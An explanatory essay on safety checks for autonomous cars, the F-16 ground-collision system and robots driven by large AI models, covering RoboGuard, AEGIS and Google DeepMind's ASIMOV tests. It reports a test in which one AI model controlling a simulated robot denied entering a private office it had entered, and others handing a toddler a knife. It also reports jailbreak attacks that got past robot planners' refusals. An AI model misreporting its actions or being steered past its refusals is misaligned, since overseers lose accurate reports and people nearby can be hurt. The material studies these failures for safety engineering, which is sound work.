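The collision detector therefore repeated the perception system's error, because it relied on the same tracks. A simpler check, which had no information about pedestrians, ended the manoeuvre. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned a different distance from the others, and a monitor that compares the wheels triggered a stop. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

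Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The industry calls the final stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The stop, or the movement needed to reach it, may not carry the least risk.

Whether the car should move depends on the probability $p$ that someone is underneath it. If dragging a person does harm $D$ and blocking the lane does expected harm $B$, moving is better only if

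$$p\,D < (1-p)\,B, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only when $p$ is below about 0.1 per cent. An estimate that low seems hard to justify a moment after the car has hit something that its tracking had just lost. Cruise's software already treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person when choosing a response, but this didn't help once the software had misjudged the side of the impact.

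Koopman argues that the car should at least have had to get permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked the lane a little longer.

There is less agreement about the first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid it and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman concludes from Exponent's own figures that the taxi would have avoided the woman if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It didn't send the brake command until 0.25 seconds before impact. Computers are supposed to react faster than human drivers, so human reaction time seems a lenient standard here.

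In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes Cruise's description of the defect: a car might pull over after a collision when it should stay still.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on something else or unconscious. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, attribute to such crashes a quarter of the US Air Force fighters destroyed in accidents over 40 years. Warnings had not solved the problem. They had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them.

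The automatic system, known as Auto GCAS, takes control instead. It works like a simplex filter with a human as the task policy:

1. It finds the aircraft's position by GPS and looks up the terrain ahead on a digital map. It scans a fan-shaped area, which bends into a turn, and reduces it to a profile of the highest points.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g.
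3. If any part of that path touches the profile, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then quickly returns control to the pilot.

It can therefore wait until a pilot would be too late to react. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second, with its wings already level. A 5 g pull-up turns the aircraft through a circle with a radius of about 1,020 metres, so it loses

$$1{,}020 \times (1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 140 \text{ metres}$$

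before it levels out. The automatic system can wait until the aircraft is a little above that height. A pilot who needs two seconds to react would lose another 200 metres, so a warning would have to sound at about 340 metres. A deliberate dive in which the pilot begins a 5 g pull-up between those heights would set off the warning but not the automatic system.

### Ranking protection last

Three rules governed the design, in order of priority:

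1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The priority is strict, so the system goes inactive when an attempted rescue might damage the aircraft or disrupt the mission. Rescuing the aircraft comes last here, whereas the lexicographic designs for learning agents usually put safety first. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

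*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists the requirements behind these rules. The system must not act during landing or in-flight refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a part it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection or turn the system off. The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* gives an example of a check that Cruise's fallback lacked. If the system can't verify the aircraft's orientation, it inhibits itself, because a recovery based on a wrong reading could pull the aircraft into the ground.

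The order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and it prevents no crashes while it is off. Suppose one system prevents every ground collision when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they use it on only half their flights. Another prevents 90 per cent of collisions when it is on, and pilots use it on 95 per cent of flights. If the danger is the same on every flight, the first prevents 50 per cent of the crashes and the second about 86 per cent. Auto GCAS acts late and rarely, which gives pilots little reason to turn it off.

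The system's record supports the design. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, in a count from 2019 or later. The laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to ground collisions of this kind and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these collisions. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes a cockpit video of the fourth confirmed rescue, in which the pilot had lost consciousness.

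Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that Auto GCAS will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet. The US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to the trade magazine Aviation Week, and *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, December 2026) reported that Israel's F-16s would soon get it.

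Carmakers can't simply copy these rules. Mountains don't move, and the F-16 carries a map of them, so its system can predict a collision accurately enough to wait until the last moment. A pedestrian may stop, turn back or speed up, so a car that waits until a collision is certain may act too late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) also notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning, which makes its decisions much easier to check than those of a learned perception system.

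It also matters who is in control when the module does nothing. If Auto GCAS goes inactive, a trained pilot is usually already flying the aircraft. When Uber's software suppressed braking, someone who had been watching it drive had to notice the danger, understand it and take over within a second.

### A learned driver beside a conventional one

Some recent cars run two complete driving systems. NVIDIA, the chip maker, combines a neural network trained to drive from sensor data with a conventional system, in which engineers have built perception, planning and control as separate stages. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the conventional system drives when an evaluator determines that the network cannot handle the situation with confidence.

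Unlike Uber's car, which switched off Volvo's braking, this design keeps a second system available. But it makes safety depend heavily on the evaluator. If the network is confident and wrong, and the evaluator accepts its output, the conventional system may never take control. If the evaluator is too cautious, the car will keep switching between the two systems and lose the smoother driving the network was meant to provide. Engineers would then be under pressure to raise the threshold for a handover, much as false alarms led Uber to delay its braking.

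Huang's description covers the principle but doesn't include the figures needed to judge it: how often the evaluator hands over control, how often it does so unnecessarily, and how often it leaves the network in charge when the conventional system would have avoided a crash. A low crash rate for the whole car wouldn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because a good network or an attentive human driver could also be responsible.

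The benefit of a second system also depends on how often both systems fail for the same reason. Suppose each system misses one hazard in 10,000, and either could stop the car. If their errors were independent, both would miss one hazard in 100 million. But if 1 per cent of each system's misses came from a cause that affects both, such as a dirty camera or a wrong map, both would miss about one hazard in a million, 100 times as many.

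## Robots run by large AI models with a separate safety check

Some newer robots take requests in ordinary language and use large AI models to decide what to do. They need a broader safety check than a car or a fighter jet because they can cause harm without a collision. For example, a robot can safely fetch a knife for a cook who asked for it, but it shouldn't hand the knife to a toddler.

### From a request to a movement

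If someone asks a household robot to bring a mug of coffee to the sofa, a language model can act as the planner. It receives the request and a description of the home, and writes a list of steps using functions the programmers have supplied, such as "go to the kitchen" and "pick up the mug". A vision-language-action model (VLA) then carries out each step. It takes camera images and a short instruction, and many times a second it outputs a command for how the robot's hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should close. Some robots have no planner and give the whole request to the VLA.

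*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planning model for Google DeepMind's robots that follows live video, talks to people and calls a vision-language-action model (VLA) as one of its tools.

Engineers can put a check at three points:

| What the check examines | Information it uses | A harm it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's words | Throwing the coffee at someone |
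| The plan | The list of steps and a map of the home | Handing the coffee to a toddler |
| The motion | Each command and the positions of nearby objects | Knocking over a lamp on the way |

### Refusing the request

Most large models are trained to refuse some harmful requests, but these refusals are weak protection for a robot. In one robot planner built on GPT-4o, only 1.3 per cent of openly harmful requests succeeded, but 92.3 per cent succeeded when researchers used an automated method to get around the refusals.

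Newer models have similar problems. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three AI models controlled real robot arms and received five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The other 278 trials didn't necessarily end in harm, since a robot can accept a task and then fail at it.

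*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Another, Fable 5.1, denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The team designed the situations to expose failures, so these aren't real-world rates. But the results suggest that a safety check shouldn't rely on the robot's own account of what it has done.

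### RoboGuard: rules for the present scene

The GPT-4o planner comes from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, who built a check on the plan called RoboGuard. It works in four steps:

1. Before the robot starts, a designer writes general rules. In the tests there were three, which were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
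2. As the robot works, its mapping software records the places it can reach and the objects and people in each.
3. A second language model receives the rules and the map, but not the user's request, so a malicious user can't influence it directly. It reasons through each rule and writes specific rules for the scene in linear temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank's shield.
4. A program turns these specific rules into an automaton and runs the plan through it. If the plan satisfies them, the robot carries it out.

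If the map shows a person in region 3, for example, the rule against harming people might become

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3}),$$

which forbids the robot to go there at any step.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the corrected plan as following the original as far as the rules allow. But the algorithm they print returns either the whole original plan or only the safety rules, which contain no steps for finishing the harmless part of the task.

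They prove that the final plan always satisfies the specific rules, whatever the planner proposes. As with the tank's shield, the proof doesn't cover harms the rules leave out.

The simulated tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. Each had ten phrasings and three kinds of environment, which gave 210 trials per attack. The team also ran 35 harmful requests on a wheeled robot. The table gives the percentage of attempts that produced the harmful behaviour:

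| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Strongest attack prepared in advance | 92.3 | 2.3 |
| Attack prepared with full access to the check and the map | Not tested | 5.2 |
| Physical robot, attack prepared in advance | 100 | 0 |

The robot completed all ten safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard. With so few tasks, a check that wrongly blocks one safe task in ten, on average, would still have about a 35 per cent chance of allowing them all. The physical robot had no failures in 35 trials, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8 per cent.

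The automaton enforces every rule it receives, so the failures came from the second language model writing the wrong rules. In some trials, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate in the office environments from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. A newer language model would probably write better rules than GPT-4o.

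### AEGIS: correcting the movement

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a check called AEGIS to a finished VLA without retraining it. AEGIS is a barrier filter, but before it can correct a command it has to work out what to avoid:

1. A separate vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton.
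2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software discards stray points and fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the rest. Another ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand.
4. The filter adjusts the VLA's commands to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

The first step uses the instruction because a filter that avoided every object would stop the robot from picking up the one it needs. The filter's own calculation takes about a third of a millisecond, less than 2 per cent of the control cycle.

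Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a simulated arm driven by a VLA called π0.5. They took 16 tasks from an existing benchmark and placed obstacles either near the target or across the arm's path, for a total of 1,600 runs. The table gives percentages of runs, first for the VLA alone and then with AEGIS:

| Task group | No collision | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0 → 68.0 | 59.3 → 68.5 |
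| Goal | 20.0 → 76.5 | 60.0 → 82.8 |
| Object | 18.0 → 71.3 | 57.5 → 72.5 |
| Long | 16.5 → 59.8 | 54.3 → 46.3 |
| Average | 17.1 → 68.9 | 57.8 → 67.5 |

In three of the four groups, the filter improved task performance as well as safety. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which could then hide the target object.

On the long tasks, completion fell by 8 points. Hu and colleagues observe that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA may behave erratically and never recover. The combination then fails even though the filter prevented a collision and the VLA would have managed from a familiar position. When the team prevented the hand from rotating, AEGIS instead raised completion of the long tasks from 35.8 to 43.8 per cent.

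A run counted as completed even if the arm hit something. The paper doesn't report how many runs were both completed and free of collisions, but its averages imply between 36 and 68 per cent with AEGIS, and at most 17 per cent without it.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand will never touch the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. However, 31 per cent of runs had a collision. AEGIS sometimes identified the wrong object, misjudged the obstacle's position or discarded points that belonged to the obstacle. It also protects only the hand, so the robot's elbow can still hit something. The team also tried AEGIS on a real arm, but presents those results as a video without rates.

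A newer method, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026), steers the VLA while it is generating a movement. Averaged over the paper's results for each task in the Object group, 84 per cent of runs were free of collisions, compared with 75 per cent for the version of AEGIS without rotation. The completion rate was 86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent. However, the runs were about 50 per cent longer, and some tasks took more than 300 steps on average. AEGIS had a limit of 300 steps, so the extra time may explain part of the higher completion rate.

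Training on safer examples is an alternative to adding a filter. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that generates varied hazardous scenes, found that more diverse training data made VLAs safer but didn't remove the gap between completing tasks and completing them safely. All these benchmark figures come from simulation, which doesn't fully capture physical contact, hardware delays or people's unpredictable behaviour.

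### What a plan leaves out

RoboGuard would probably approve the plan to bring coffee to the sofa, since going to the kitchen, picking up a mug and going to the sofa are all harmless steps. The plan doesn't specify how full the mug is, how fast the arm swings or whether the mug passes over a child's head. The child may also walk in after the check approves the plan. RoboGuard can write a new rule when the map changes, but only once the mapping software records the child. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may not suit cases where the robot's physical movement is critical to safety.

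A motion check has the opposite gap, since it can prevent collisions but miss other kinds of harm. AEGIS would let the arm carry a knife to a toddler as long as the hand didn't hit the obstacle. It would also let the robot pour coffee over a laptop, because it has no rule about liquids.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues treat planning and control as separate stages and ask for different evidence about each. A planner can fail by using the wrong safety limit or by not listing the safe option. A command can fail because it comes too late, exceeds what the motors can do or goes wrong during a handover to a backup. They therefore warn that a motion filter may prevent every visible accident while a planning fault goes unnoticed. For a home robot, engineers would want to record how often the filter intervenes, because frequent corrections could be the only sign of a bad planner.

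### Google DeepMind's layers and tests

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's layers of safety checks, which range from reasoning about whether an action is sensible to low-level systems that prevent collisions. The company has also published ASIMOV, a series of tests that mostly evaluate the reasoning.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of ASIMOV, which drew on hospital injury reports and contained 500,000 situations. The best result was 84.3 per cent agreement with the desired answers, using written principles that the team had generated automatically. ASIMOV-2.0 added videos and physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) gives the examples of a box too heavy to lift and a hot coffee that a robot shouldn't hand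 to a child.

ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu report that the planning model, ER 2, stopped a humanoid robot when someone came near and resumed only when the area was clear, but they don't report how often it did so. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the stopping feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so a factory would still need a certified way to stop the robot.

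Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the latest version on 10 November and described it as more dexterous, reliable and safe. Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether robots resist harmful requests disguised as routine tasks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the company said Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 82 per cent for ER 2. But the company didn't say that the 99.5 per cent came from the new test. It also described Argon as a simulation engine that helped to develop version 2.5, so the figure may not apply to the model that moves the robot's arms.

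### One error that passes both the planner and the check

RoboGuard's planner and its check use the same map. If the mapping software fails to record a person lying on the floor, the planner may choose a route through that spot, and the check will lack the information to write a rule against it. Ravichandran and colleagues list this dependence on an accurate map as a limitation. In their tests, the planner and the check also both ran on GPT-4o, so both could miss the same danger. For example, if the model doesn't associate a hammer with violence, the planner may send the robot to fetch one for an angry person, and the check may allow it.

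Better reasoning in the safety check can't fix errors in the map. Suppose the map omits 1 per cent of the people in the robot's path, and the check makes a mistake in 1 per cent of the cases where the map is right. The check would then miss about 2 per cent of people. Reducing its reasoning mistakes to a tenth would lower this to 1.1 per cent, and eliminating them would still leave 1 per cent.

AEGIS is more independent because it uses a different model from the VLA and an extra depth measurement, but AEGIS and the VLA both depend on cameras. A clear glass vase could be hard for the VLA to recognise and leave too few depth points for AEGIS to fit an ellipsoid around it. In Google DeepMind's design, ER 2 both plans the task and decides when to stop for a person, so if it fails to detect someone, it may send the robot towards them and fail to stop the robot. The low-level collision system then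 has to prevent the accident, and how much it helps depends on whether it has its own sensors.

Wang and colleagues make the same point about systems that use one network to predict the future and choose actions. Prediction and action selection can fail together because they share data and internal representations. A planner may also detect no violations in its predictions because they leave out the dangerous event.

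The most direct fix is a simple sensor that uses neither the map nor the large models, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot when anything comes within half a metre. The scanner would detect many of the people missing from the map, much as the wheel monitor stopped Cruise's taxi after the collision detector failed. But it would also stop the household robot before it could hand anyone a mug. Engineers would have to turn the scanner off during handovers, and if the planner determines when a handover has begun, its mistakes can again disable the check.
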